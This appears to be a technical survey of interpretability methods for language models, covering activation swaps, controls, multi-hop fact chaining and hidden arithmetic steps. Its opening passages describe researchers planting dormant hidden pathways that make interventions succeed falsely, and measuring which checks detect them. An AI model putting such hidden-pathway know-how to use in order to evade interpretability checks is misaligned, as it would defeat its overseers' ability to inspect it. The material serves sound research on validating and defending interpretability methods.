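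In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful swaps are pernicious. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added hidden pathways to GPT-2 Small and three larger models, with up to 7 billion weights. Each planted unit stays at zero unless the activity along some direction exceeds its highest value on any of the test prompts, so the models behave as before on those prompts. After each intervention, they switched the planted units off and checked whether the intervention still produced the expected answer. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "king", and choosing a verb form to match its subject.

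Discarding swaps whose altered activations lie far from those in ordinary runs worked badly as a precaution. Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by how well it picked out the false successes, which were the swaps that depended on a planted pathway. A score of 0.5 again means no better than guessing. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the false successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

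Checking the layers after the swap worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron to stay within the range it had in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score on the three larger models fell to 0.39 to 0.70. A refinement that compares combinations of neurons reversed part of this drop, but not reliably.

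When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways of the detectable kind, these pathways supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task. In GPT-2, a training penalty for unusual activity in later layers reduced the share of such successes from nearly all to under 5%.

A planted pathway shows what can happen, but not how often. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also trained DAS while preventing it from using the genuine direction or the main directions of variation at the last token. It still succeeded on the verb task, and about 30% of those successes depended on abnormal activity in later layers. The GPT-2 and Pythia results are reassuring, but the check would have missed pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range.

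### When the model uses the step but the swap fails

If a model stores the same information in several places, changing one of them may have little effect. Wu and colleagues tried to change GPT-2's information about the name's position by swapping a direction in one layer 8 attention head at a time, and the accuracy was 0% for every head. Swapping in the two most important heads together still gave less than 20%, but a swap in the combined output of all the heads reached about 48%. A researcher who tested only single heads would have concluded that none of them carried the information.

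Spreading a variable over layers has the same effect. When Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from D's token in layer 1 alone, the models gave the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases. When they replaced it in every layer, the figure rose to 99.84%.

A model can also compensate for an intervention, which researchers call *self-repair*. McGrath and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023, according to Makelov and colleagues. Some later components normally contribute little but become active when an earlier one is removed. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, 3 of which come from one attention head. Removing the head should reduce the lead to 2, but if a backup component then contributes 2 points, the lead is 4 and the head appears to contribute only 1.

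The rescaling at the end of the network can hide an effect even without a backup component. If removing a head shortens the final vector from length 10 to length 8, the rescaling makes the remaining contributions 25% larger. A swap probably causes less compensation than an ablation, whether from backup components or rescaling, because it leaves a value of roughly the usual size in place.

To detect self-repair, the experimenter can repeat the intervention while holding the later components fixed at their outputs from the unaltered run. If the answer's score changes much more when they are held fixed than when they are not, the later components were compensating. To address redundancy, the experimenter can intervene on several heads, tokens or layers together, as in the J-lens swaps. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) altered ten layers at once in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in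 Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*.

Researchers measured how far they had to push a model's activations along a J-lens direction before its answer changed. They used the direction for the word that ranked first in the most layers, and expressed the push as a fraction of the activation's length. In Llama-3.1-8B, on a set of trivia questions, the average push needed was 0.15 for correct answers and 0.05 for wrong ones. Correct answers were harder to change on average in all three models and on all five datasets they tried.

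This matters for swaps because researchers usually keep only the problems a model solves correctly, and those may be the ones whose answers are hardest to change. The word that Komanduri and colleagues pushed along may often have been the answer rather than an intermediate step, so their finding may not hold for intermediates. Still, it is sensible to try several strengths before reporting that a swap has no effect, and to check that later neurons stay within their normal ranges at the higher strengths.

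### Controls

A *random subspace*, the baseline in the Alpaca experiments, is a fair control only if swapping it changes the activation as much as swapping the learned subspace. On average, 22 random directions in a stream of 3,840 entries capture 0.6% of the squared length of the difference between two activations, or about 8% of the length. Without rescaling, the random swap will almost always fail because it changes the activation so little.

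A *shuffled donor* tests whether the swap transfers a value. The experimenter keeps the old prediction but replaces the donor with one that has a different intermediate value. If the model still answers 57 when the new donor's bracket equals 30, the learned directions push it towards 57 whatever the donor contains. If the swap transfers the donor's value, the answer should change to 67.

| What goes wrong | Sign | Control |
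|---|---|---|
| The quantity is present, but later computation does not read it | A probe succeeds, but replacing what later positions read does not change the answer | Donors that differ in one input at a time; the same probe on an untrained model |
| The swap joins a disconnected direction to a dormant one | A narrow swap has more effect than a swap of the whole activation | Whole-activation swap; the same swap without the disconnected part |
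| The swap joins two directions that the model uses for different things | A hypothesis known to be false scores as well as the true one | A second method of finding the directions, such as a difference of means |
| The alignment map does the computing | High accuracy on an untrained model or one that cannot do the task | Held-out values; a linear map |
| The directions push towards a fixed answer | The old prediction still comes true with a different donor | Shuffled donor |
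| Any large enough change gives the predicted answer | Arbitrary directions do nearly as well as the learned ones | Random subspace, with a change of the same size |
| The altered activation triggers abnormal activity | The effect disappears when later neurons stay within their normal ranges | Clamping later neurons to those ranges |
| Other copies of the step remain | Single swaps fail, but joint swaps succeed | Swapping at several heads, tokens or layers together |
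| Later components compensate | The effect grows when later components cannot respond | Clamping later components to their unaltered outputs |
| The swap is too weak | The predicted answer becomes more likely without ranking first | Several strengths, with a check for abnormal activity |

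## Chains of two facts

A model that completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may first work out that John Lennon performed the song and then recall his wife. Lennon is the *bridge entity*, the unnamed item that connects the two facts. The model could also recall Ono directly, so researchers have looked for the bridge entity in the activations and then replaced it.

### A second step that starts too late

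In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues found substantial evidence that models recall the bridge entity, but only moderate evidence that they then use it. Only the evidence for recall became stronger with model size.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), offered an explanation for the weak second step. They found that models identify the bridge entity in early layers and begin the second step only in later ones. If the prompt mentions John Lennon, the early layers can look up his wife. In the chained question, the model identifies Lennon only partway through the network. The remaining layers may not store the fact about his wife, and a single forward pass cannot go back to the layers that do.

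They tested this by copying an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there, a method they call *back-patching*. If Lennon becomes available at layer 15, but the fact about his wife is stored in layers 8 to 12, copying the layer-15 activation to layer 7 gives those layers a chance to use it. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had answered incorrectly, at least one back-patch produced the right answer.

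The 66% counts cases where at least one pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so the search may find a right answer by accident. Someone also has to know the answer to recognise which pair worked, so the 66% is an upper limit on what rerouting could gain, not an accuracy that a user could obtain. A useful control would be to run the same search for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another musician's wife.

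Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the attribution graphs described earlier. The prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both a chain and a shortcut here.

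### Swapping the bridge entity in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests the same thing without a feature dictionary, using J-lens swaps such as "ant" for "spider". The swaps worked on 54% of 50 prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in the two larger models. Because the replacements were random, a successful swap had to make the model retrieve a fact about an entity that nothing in the prompt suggested. This would be hard to explain if the models had only memorised each question with its answer.

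The failures are harder to interpret because a swap can fail either when the model recalls the answer directly or when the J-lens vector captures the bridge entity poorly. Haiku's lower score could mean that smaller models chain facts less often, or only that the lens fits Haiku less well.

The 90-prompt experiment partly addresses this, because its directions came from average activations instead of the J-lens. The J-space component of these directions had a 61% success rate, almost the same as the 60% for plain J-lens vectors. This agreement is only limited confirmation, because the J-space component is a sum of J-lens vectors. But the researchers chose that sum to match a vector they had estimated from other prompts, which ask different questions about the same entity, so it probably doesn't capture a direction specific to one question.

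The middle step can be in a different language from the answer. Anthropic's researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the model answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the English words with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). The model seems to find the opposite first, partly in English, and then translate it into Chinese.

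### Whether France and Paris share a direction

A successful swap does not prove that the model takes two steps in sequence. Neel Nanda, whose replication on Qwen came up earlier, considered another explanation for prompts such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might have a general direction for "Frenchness", which gives France when combined with "is a country" and Paris when combined with "is a capital":

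*France = Frenchness + country, Paris = Frenchness + capital*

*China = Chineseness + country, Beijing = Chineseness + capital*

The model could then work out in parallel that champagne is French and that the question asks for a capital, and add the two. It would never need to identify the country first. Swapping France for China would still produce "Beijing", because

*China − France = Chineseness − Frenchness = Beijing − Paris*

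If a shared direction explained the result, swapping the country would change the activation in the same way as swapping the capital, differing only in strength. The two swaps should then work about equally well at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda concluded that the shared direction is an unlikely explanation.

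However, Nanda also reported that the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts he looked at in Qwen 3.6 27B. This could be because there is a shared direction, because Qwen takes the second step soon after the first, or because a lens fitted on only 25 prompts can't separate the two vectors. He did not say how many prompts behaved this way, so we can't tell whether they are exceptions.

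The Anthropic comparison also covers only the trials in which the swap succeeded, and it reports a median, so some prompts may have little or no gap. The lens may also fit some answers badly. Number words swapped poorly in the other test described earlier, so a late or weak swap of a number answer may partly reflect a poor direction for that number. Prompts about countries and capitals avoid this problem.

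A shared direction is more plausible for some facts than for others. A country and its capital appear together in many texts, so their vectors could easily have a common part. The number 8 is the answer to questions about spiders, octopuses and the bits in a byte, and its vector can't lie close to the vectors for all of these. I therefore find the change from 8 to 6 harder to explain this way than a change from Paris to Beijing. The Chinese antonym is the weakest case, because "big" and 大 mean the same thing. Nanda expects such translations to have similar vectors. If so, swapping the English words may have partly swapped the Chinese answer as well.

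Using one swap for several questions does not show whether later layers look up facts about whichever country they receive. When Anthropic's researchers swapped France for China in prompts that named France, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. We would expect this result if later layers look up such facts, but also if the swap replaced a general association with France by one with China.

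### Capitals from pictures of flags

In the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, the first step can be recognising an image. In an experiment from *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, researchers showed the model a Canadian flag and asked for the capital of that country. The model answered "Ottawa", and neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word "Canada".

Swapping the J-lens coordinates of "Canada" and "Australia" made the model name the country as Australia, but when asked for the capital, it still answered "Ottawa". The researchers suspected that a concept from an image is spread over more vocabulary directions than one that enters the model as a word. They therefore selected 25 directions for each country, repeatedly adding the one that best accounted for how the activation differed from the average for other countries. For Canada, these included "Canadian" and "maple". When they replaced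 the activation's values along the selected directions with those from a donor run on the Australian flag, the answer changed to "Canberra".

Across pairs drawn from 50 flag images, as few as five directions per country redirected the answer to nearly every question about a capital. A set built from spellings, translations and other forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half, although it contained about eight directions per country. When the question was which country the flag represented, almost any set changed the answer. Changing what the model looks up about a country seems to require changing more of the activation than changing which country it names.

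The swap may have transferred the answer itself, because the donor run also asked for the capital. The researchers excluded the capitals' names when selecting directions, but other directions can still carry information about the answer. Two of the five directions with the largest weights for Canada were for the fragments ".c" and "bc", whose roles are hard to interpret. The main experiment also edited every layer of the language part, including the late ones, where the answer has already formed. A donor run that showed the Australian flag and asked for the currency would be more informative.

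### Recalling candidates in parallel

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute that models generally work through a chain one step at a time. They propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, and attention in later layers selects the one that fits the question. On this account, the model can recall the answer at the last token from the context alone, before it has identified the bridge entity anywhere. They compare this early recall to a person's intuition, which may influence the final judgement without being part of the reasoning.

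They write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes. For two facts it is approximately

*P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × P(bridge | subject) × P(answer | bridge) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + other routes*

Stepwise chaining is the special case in which the first term supplies almost everything. Several observations would look different if the second term dominated.

| What researchers observe or do | If the model chains the facts | If it recalls the answer directly |
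|---|---|---|
| The order in which entities become readable | Bridge entity first | Either order |
| Swap the bridge entity early enough | The answer follows the new entity | The original answer stays |
| Remove the first fact from the model | The answer is lost | The answer may survive |
| Disrupt early activations at the last token | Little effect | The answer becomes less likely |
| Back-patch a later activation | Can help | Can help |

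To examine the order, Liu and colleagues tested two older open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions with two to four steps from MQuAKE, an existing dataset. They kept the questions for which the model had correctly answered both the whole question and each individual step. They then used Patchscopes, which has the model describe its own activations, to find the earliest layer at which each entity appeared.

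On four-step questions in Llama, the final answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity appeared at the subject's token, at layer 5.6. A strict chain can't work in this order. On two-step questions, the bridge entity came first, at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer followed at layer 10.1. Liu and colleagues report no inversion there.

Their counts for individual questions don't fit that statement well. In 37% of the 258 two-step questions for which they could read both entities in Llama, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity. The share rose to 46% for three-step questions and 70% for four-step questions. So either a considerable minority of two-step answers do not depend on the bridge entity, or the readout often detects the answer too early.

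There is some evidence for the second possibility. Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes can produce random output when applied to early layers, and that common names, such as those of countries and cities, can appear in it by chance. If long chains tend to end in such names, this error alone would make the inversion grow with the number of steps. Liu and colleagues tried to correct for it by discarding the 90% of descriptions that least resembled the question. On four-step questions in Llama, one version of this filter reduced the gap between the answer and the bridge entity from 1.4 layers to 0.2, and another reduced it to 0.8. In GPT-J, the final answer never appeared earlier on average than the first bridge entity, with or without a filter.

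An early readout also doesn't show that the model uses the information read out. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran each question a second time with random noise added to the subject's input vector. They copied single activations from the noisy run into a normal one and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, it fell more when they copied early activations at the last few tokens than when they copied those at the subject, especially in longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, copying early activations at the last few tokens had a much smaller effect than copying those at the subject. This suggests that GPT-J relies more on direct recall. But the experiment only shows that the activations carried something useful about the subject, which may not have been the recalled answer.

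The swaps in Claude test the dispute more directly, because the two accounts predict different answers after a swap. Suppose the chain contributes a probability of 0.5 to the original answer and direct recall contributes 0.3. A perfect swap of the bridge entity moves the 0.5 to the new answer and leaves 0.3 on the original, so the new answer ranks first. If the two numbers were reversed, the original answer would still rank first. Success on 70% of prompts would then mean that the chain outweighed direct recall on at least that share, but not that direct recall contributed nothing. Merin's successful swaps of the country at the city's token in Qwen2.5-7B support the same conclusion.

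Other evidence supports a direct route for some questions. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered certain multi-step questions after researchers had removed the first fact. The connection from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku would be another example of such a route. Back-patching fits both accounts. Liu and colleagues suggest that it works because the later activation helps the early layers recall the answer, rather than because it lets the second step happen in the right layers.

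I think the two-step evidence favours chaining as the main route in the Claude models, with direct recall alongside it. The question is more open for longer chains and weaker models. The parallel account is hard to refute because it includes chaining as one possible route, which makes it compatible with almost any order of readouts. Its clearest test would be to swap the bridge entity in the questions where the answer appears before that entity. If the answer still changed to match the new entity, its early appearance would be a by-product.

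### Why a model can know both facts and still fail

Of the two-step MQuAKE questions for which Llama 3 8B had learned both facts, it answered 609 correctly and 420 incorrectly. When it answered incorrectly, Liu and colleagues found less trace of the later entities in the chain, especially in the early layers at the last token. The reason is hard to identify in a pretrained model because nobody knows which facts and combinations of facts its training data contained. Two groups therefore trained small transformers on data in which they controlled every fact.

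Zhang and colleagues taught an eight-layer network 40,000 invented facts. The training data also included chains built from 95% of these facts. The other 5% appeared only on their own, and the network could not use them as the second step of a chain.

Its first step worked well. By layer 5, the bridge entity was readable at the token for the first relation, and in the layers above, the answer became readable at the token for the second. Early in training, replacing the layer-5 activation with one for the same entity from a different fact usually made the network lose the correct answer, but later the two activations became interchangeable. These replacements succeeded more often as accuracy on new chains rose. Activations from the 5% of facts became interchangeable later still, and when they did, the network began to answer chains that started with those facts.

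The second step failed because the network had stored the fact in its lower layers, where the second step could not use it. When the network learns that Lennon's spouse is Ono, its input contains both "Lennon" and "spouse". The lower layers retrieve Ono at the "spouse" token, and the upper layers only have to turn this result into an output. In the chained question, Lennon is not available until layer 5, so the upper layers have to combine Lennon with "spouse". They were never trained to do this for a fact that appeared only on its own. Biran and colleagues gave essentially the same explanation for pretrained models.

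Zhang and colleagues supported this explanation with two results. First, a linear map predicted the final activation from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, which suggests that the upper layers do little more than translate. The same kind of map did clearly worse for chains. Second, they trained the upper layers further on the neglected facts, supplying them as activations for the entity and the relation instead of as words. The network then improved substantially on the chains it had failed, although the extra training contained no chains. The second result is stronger evidence because it comes from changing the supposed cause and observing the effect.

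Another remedy was to give the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that the network applies the same layers twice. The network could then use what it had learned about Lennon from inputs that named him, even when it had to work out for itself that the person was Lennon. Accuracy on chains whose second fact had appeared only on its own in training rose from near chance to 97% if the first fact had been part of chains, and to 84% if it had not. On real facts in natural language, the figures were 79% and 66%.

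The repeated layers also changed how the network represented the bridge entity. In the ordinary network, the layer-5 activation for an inferred entity had a cosine similarity of almost zero with the layer-1 activation for the same entity as an input word. In the looped network, the similarity was 0.81. The success of back-patching in large pretrained models suggests that they already represent inferred and written entities more similarly than the ordinary network does. Otherwise, back-patching should rarely work, because the lower layers couldn't use the activations patched into them.

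Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, propose a reason for this. To use the same example, nothing in training on single facts requires a network to represent Lennon the same way as an answer and as an input. They trained a GPT-2 network from scratch on single facts only, then copied its activation after "Imagine, performer" into the place of "Lennon" in "Lennon, spouse". The network completely failed to produce "Ono".

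They then added examples in which the network had to repeat the bridge entity, so that "Lennon" gives "Lennon". They call this an *identity bridge*. With these examples, the copied activation worked, and the network could answer chains it had never seen. When they kept such examples for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy closely matched the proportion they kept. Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition, so pretraining probably teaches large models something similar.

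That success doesn't necessarily mean the network learned to chain facts. Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer model in which every input token adds a fixed score to every possible output. The invented scores below show how such a model can answer correctly without a middle step. The example's second song is "Heroes" by David Bowie, whose wife is Iman.

| Token in the prompt | Lennon | Bowie | Ono | Iman |
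|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Lennon" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "performer" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "spouse" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

"Imagine" and "performer" give Lennon 3 points, more than any other output. "Lennon" and "spouse" give Ono 4, and "Lennon" alone gives Lennon. For the unseen question, "Imagine", "performer" and "spouse" add up to 3 for Lennon, 1 for Bowie, 4 for Ono and 3 for Iman, so the model correctly answers Ono. But it does so without computing who performed the song. Ono's one-point lead over Iman comes directly from "Imagine".

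The identity bridge produces that point indirectly. Because "Lennon" has to lead to both Lennon and Ono, its row contains a preference for each. Gradient descent favours solutions in which related rows share structure, so "Imagine", which also has to lead to Lennon, acquires the preference for Ono. Lin and colleagues proved that, for the simplest version of the task and with enough entities, this model answers every unseen chain correctly with the identity bridge and every one incorrectly without it.

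It is less certain that full transformers use the same shortcut. Lin and colleagues made the task harder by giving each starting entity up to nine chains, and GPT-2's accuracy fell much as the simplified model's did. They take this as a sign that the two models share a mechanism, but two models can fail on the same problems for different reasons. Stronger weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) or smaller initial weights restored much of GPT-2's accuracy. The activations for "Imagine, performer" then moved closer to those for "Lennon", as one would expect if the network had begun to represent the middle step.

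Lin and colleagues also trained pretrained language models further on single facts, then tested them on questions that left out the middle relation, such as in which city a novel "was born". For chained questions that the models had newly learned to answer, the author's birthplace became much more likely even when the question left out the author. They read this as a direct association between the novel and the city. But a model could also reach that city by chaining if it took the question to be about the novel's author. Swapping the author in the activations would distinguish the two explanations, because the city would stay the same if the association were direct.

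## Arithmetic with several steps

Arithmetic suits swaps because almost any number can replace another and the predicted answer is exact. If a model solving "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" used 63 in place of 21, it should answer 133, a number that nothing in the prompt suggests. But a number, unlike a country or an animal, has parts, such as its rough size and its last digit. The directions that distinguish 21 from 25 may encode either or both, and a swap that changes only some of these directions may give a number that matches neither run.

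### How activations encode a number

The simplest layout is a line, a single direction along which the coordinate grows with the number. This conveys rough size, but neighbouring numbers lie close together. On a line from 0 to 100, 21 and 22 are a hundredth of the line's length apart, so a little interference from other information could turn one into the other.

Another layout stores each digit separately, with a 2 in the tens place in one set of directions and a 1 in the units place in another. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) recount in *Modular Arithmetic* that earlier researchers could recover a number's digits with probes, but not its full value. This is surprising in a model such as Llama 3 8B, which receives "347" as a single token rather than as separate digits.

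A number can also lie on a circle. For a chosen period T, the number n has the position

*(cos(360° × n / T), sin(360° × n / T))*

These two coordinates are *Fourier features*. The angle repeats every T numbers, so it encodes the remainder when n is divided by T. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found such features in models trained on ordinary text. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, trained probes on sums in Llama-3.1-8B and reliably recovered six periods. The table shows where 21 and 22 lie on each circle.

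| Period | Angle of 21 | Angle of 22 | Numbers from 1 to 40 at the same angle as 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | All odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 1, 6, 11, 16, 21, 26, 31, 36 |
| 10 | 36° | 72° | 1, 11, 21, 31 |
| 20 | 18° | 36° | 1, 21 |
| 50 | 151.2° | 158.4° | 21 |
| 100 | 75.6° | 79.2° | 21 |

Suppose such an activation represents the number 21. A rough estimate of the number's size puts it between 17 and 26, and the angle on the circle of period 10 is 36°, so the number ends in 1. The only number in that range that ends in 1 is 21.

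Every number from 0 to 99 has its own angle on the circle of period 100, so that circle would be enough in principle. But 21 and 22 are less than 4° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle of period 10 and 180° on the circle of period 2, so the short periods help to separate neighbours. Feucht and colleagues tested this by switching off two neurons that write to the circle of period 2. Probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the opposite parity.

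Combining the line with a circle gives a helix, shaped like a coil spring. With a period of 10, each step from one number to the next moves up slightly and 36° around, so 31 sits directly above 21. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes numbers in several mid-sized models as a helix with several periods at once.

Circles also make addition easy, because the angles add up. With a period of 10, 4 lies at 144° and 17 at 252°. Together they make 396°, which is one full turn plus 36°, the angle of numbers ending in 1. In coordinates, the same step requires multiplication:

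*cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β*

Many current models can multiply this way. In Llama, each MLP neuron multiplies two separate readings of the activation, so one can respond to the first number and the other to the second.

Models differ in how much they rely on circles. Juan and colleagues learned the directions that control a printed answer, then swapped only the 11 that best matched Fourier features. This recovered 84% of the full effect in Llama-3.1-8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B-it. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), when a network learns addition from scratch, how numbers are split into tokens determines whether periodic features appear. If each sum is a single token, several strategies work, and the layout varies with the procedure used to update the weights.

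The same layout can also have different orientations within one model. Gemma can read "17 + 35" as text or from an image. Juan and colleagues used directions learned on text to swap answers to image problems, and vice versa. On average, these directions had 53.2% of the effect of directions learned on the problem's own format. Rotating and rescaling the change to fit that format raised this to 91.4%. Numbers from images had the same relative arrangement as numbers from text but were about two-thirds as far apart. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a concept of number in a given format, because the directions may be oriented for a different one.

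### An unspoken sum in a question about months

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, a number that appears in neither the question nor the answer, and then converting 14 to February. The model does arrange the 12 months in a circle at the token that names a month, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six places around that circle.

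They first used DAS to find where the model combines the two inputs. At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping the starting month or the number of months gave the predicted answer in over 95% of cases. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the result worked almost perfectly. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and plain addition. The circle of months did not become reliably readable at the last token until layers 22 to 25, too late to have produced the result.

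The researchers then transferred the result from a question about months into an unrelated addition problem. If the donor is "six months after August", the model should answer the addition problem with 14. Such transfers gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The model never answered with a month. DAS had learned the directions by training on each task separately, so it had not been optimised for the transfer.

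The transferred number was also the sum before wrapping around the year. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers when transferred into the addition problem. Transfers also worked in the other direction. Moving the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as often as it answered comparable questions correctly without intervention.

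This shows where some mistakes occur. Llama often gets "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the result from incorrectly answered month questions into an addition problem, the model still produced the correct sum, such as 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. They did not work out how that conversion happens, but it is probably not general modular arithmetic, because Llama performed poorly when asked directly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24.

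To test the circles, the researchers took the Fourier directions that their probes had found on plain addition and used them to change sums in the other tasks. For "four months after March", moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Probability shifted to the intended answers, which shows that these directions affect the answer, unlike the unused quotient in the base-conversion models. But the researchers had to make the features ten times their normal strength. This suggests that later layers also use information outside these directions, and it leaves some doubt about whether the model responds the same way to normal values.

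### From 21 to 42 to 49

The month question has one hidden number, but "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" has two, 21 and 42, and the second depends on the first. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers tracked both numbers through the layers of Claude Opus 4.5, which correctly answers 49. They measure depth on a scale from 0 at the first layer to 100 at the last.

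None of the three values appears in the J-lens in roughly the first third of the model. All three then rise in the ranking together and separate only at a depth of about 71, where 21 reaches first place. 42 replaces it about eight points later, and 49 reaches the top only in the final layers. The ranks of many numbers may well improve once the model recognises an arithmetic problem, so the early rise of 49 doesn't necessarily mean that the model already has the answer.

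The order alone is weak evidence that the model uses the values, so the researchers also changed each value by adding a difference of mean activations at one layer at a time. To change the bracket's value from 21 to another number v, for example, they subtracted the mean for prompts whose bracket equals 21 from the mean for prompts whose bracket equals v, and added the result. They then subtracted the model's score for 49 from its score for the answer that v implies. A difference above zero means the model prefers the new answer.

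| Value changed | Where the change makes the model prefer the new answer |
|---|---|
| First sum, 21 | Around depth 71, with no effect earlier or later |
| Product, 42 | Around depth 79 |
| Final answer, 49 | Only in the last few layers |

These depths match those from the J-lens, although the directions came from averages rather than the lens. The narrow window for 21 also fits a stepwise calculation, in which changing the 21 no longer matters once the model has doubled it. The match is somewhat coarse because the researchers report 25 layers spread evenly over the scale, so the gap between 21 and 42 is only about two of the measured layers.

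Brackets that add up to 25 contain slightly larger numbers than brackets that add up to 21, so applying the difference between the two averages may also shift any trace of the two inputs. If that explained the effect, the change should also work at earlier depths, where the inputs are already available, but it did not.

Anthropic's researchers examined the same problem in Sonnet 4.5 with a kind of attribution graph whose nodes are J-lens vectors. The graph again contained 21, 42 and 49, in that order, at the last token. The node for 42 received input from 21 and from "doubled", which suggests that the model had merged "times" and "2" into one operation. The number 2 had no node of its own.

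Such a graph is incomplete because most of the influence on the answer came from activity that the researchers could not name using the J-lens. They therefore tested the graph by swapping J-lens coordinates at every token throughout the upper half of the network.

| Swap | Answer it implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
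| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 4 or 17 for another number | Depends on the new sum | Almost no effect |
| 7 for another number | 42 plus the new number | The implied answer becomes much more likely, but 49 stays first |

In the first two rows, the same number, 63, leads to 133 or 70 depending on which value it replaces, so the swap can't simply be pushing the model towards one answer. The result of replacing 21 also counts against the alternative calculation described earlier, in which the model doubles 4 and 17 separately and never computes their sum.

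Anthropic's researchers conclude that the first addition, 4 + 17, takes place outside the J-space and that only its result, 21, enters it. This would explain the failure with 4 and 17, even though the model uses both numbers. In the graph, 21 appeared with some input from a "seventeen" node and none from the 4. The final addition seems to be split, with the 7 partly inside the J-space and partly outside it.

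### Many partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models add using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent procedure like the one taught in schools. The bag is a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the inputs or the result. One neuron might respond when the result is between 90 and 110, and another when it is even. On their account, each neuron makes a set of answers more likely, and the right answer gets the most support in total.

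Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found a related split in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first path might narrow the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second determines that it ends in 5, so the sum must be 95.

Anthropic's researchers later used the J-lens to examine three addition features from that study. The features come from a *transcoder*, a network trained to imitate an MLP using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads one direction from the activation and writes another back. The original study had recorded the three features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the J-lens added a list of the numbers that each feature reads and writes.

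One feature is active when the last two digits of either input are 80 to 85. Another is active when both inputs lie in certain ranges, mostly 25 to 40 or 75 to 90, and makes the corresponding range of sums more likely. The third is active when the sum ends in 95. It responds to numbers ending in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are close to 95, and it makes 95 more likely and competing answers less likely. It seems to be a point where the model combines the estimate of size with the last digit.

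The partial rules describe how a model computes one sum, and the sequence from 21 to 49 describes how it passes the result of one operation to the next, so the two accounts are mostly compatible. A model could produce 21 with dozens of overlapping rules and still double it in a separate step. The accounts would conflict only if rules led straight from the four numbers in the prompt to 49, but then changing 21 to 63 should not have produced 133.

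Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama that fit both descriptions. These neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP, write strongly to the directions that hold the sum. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

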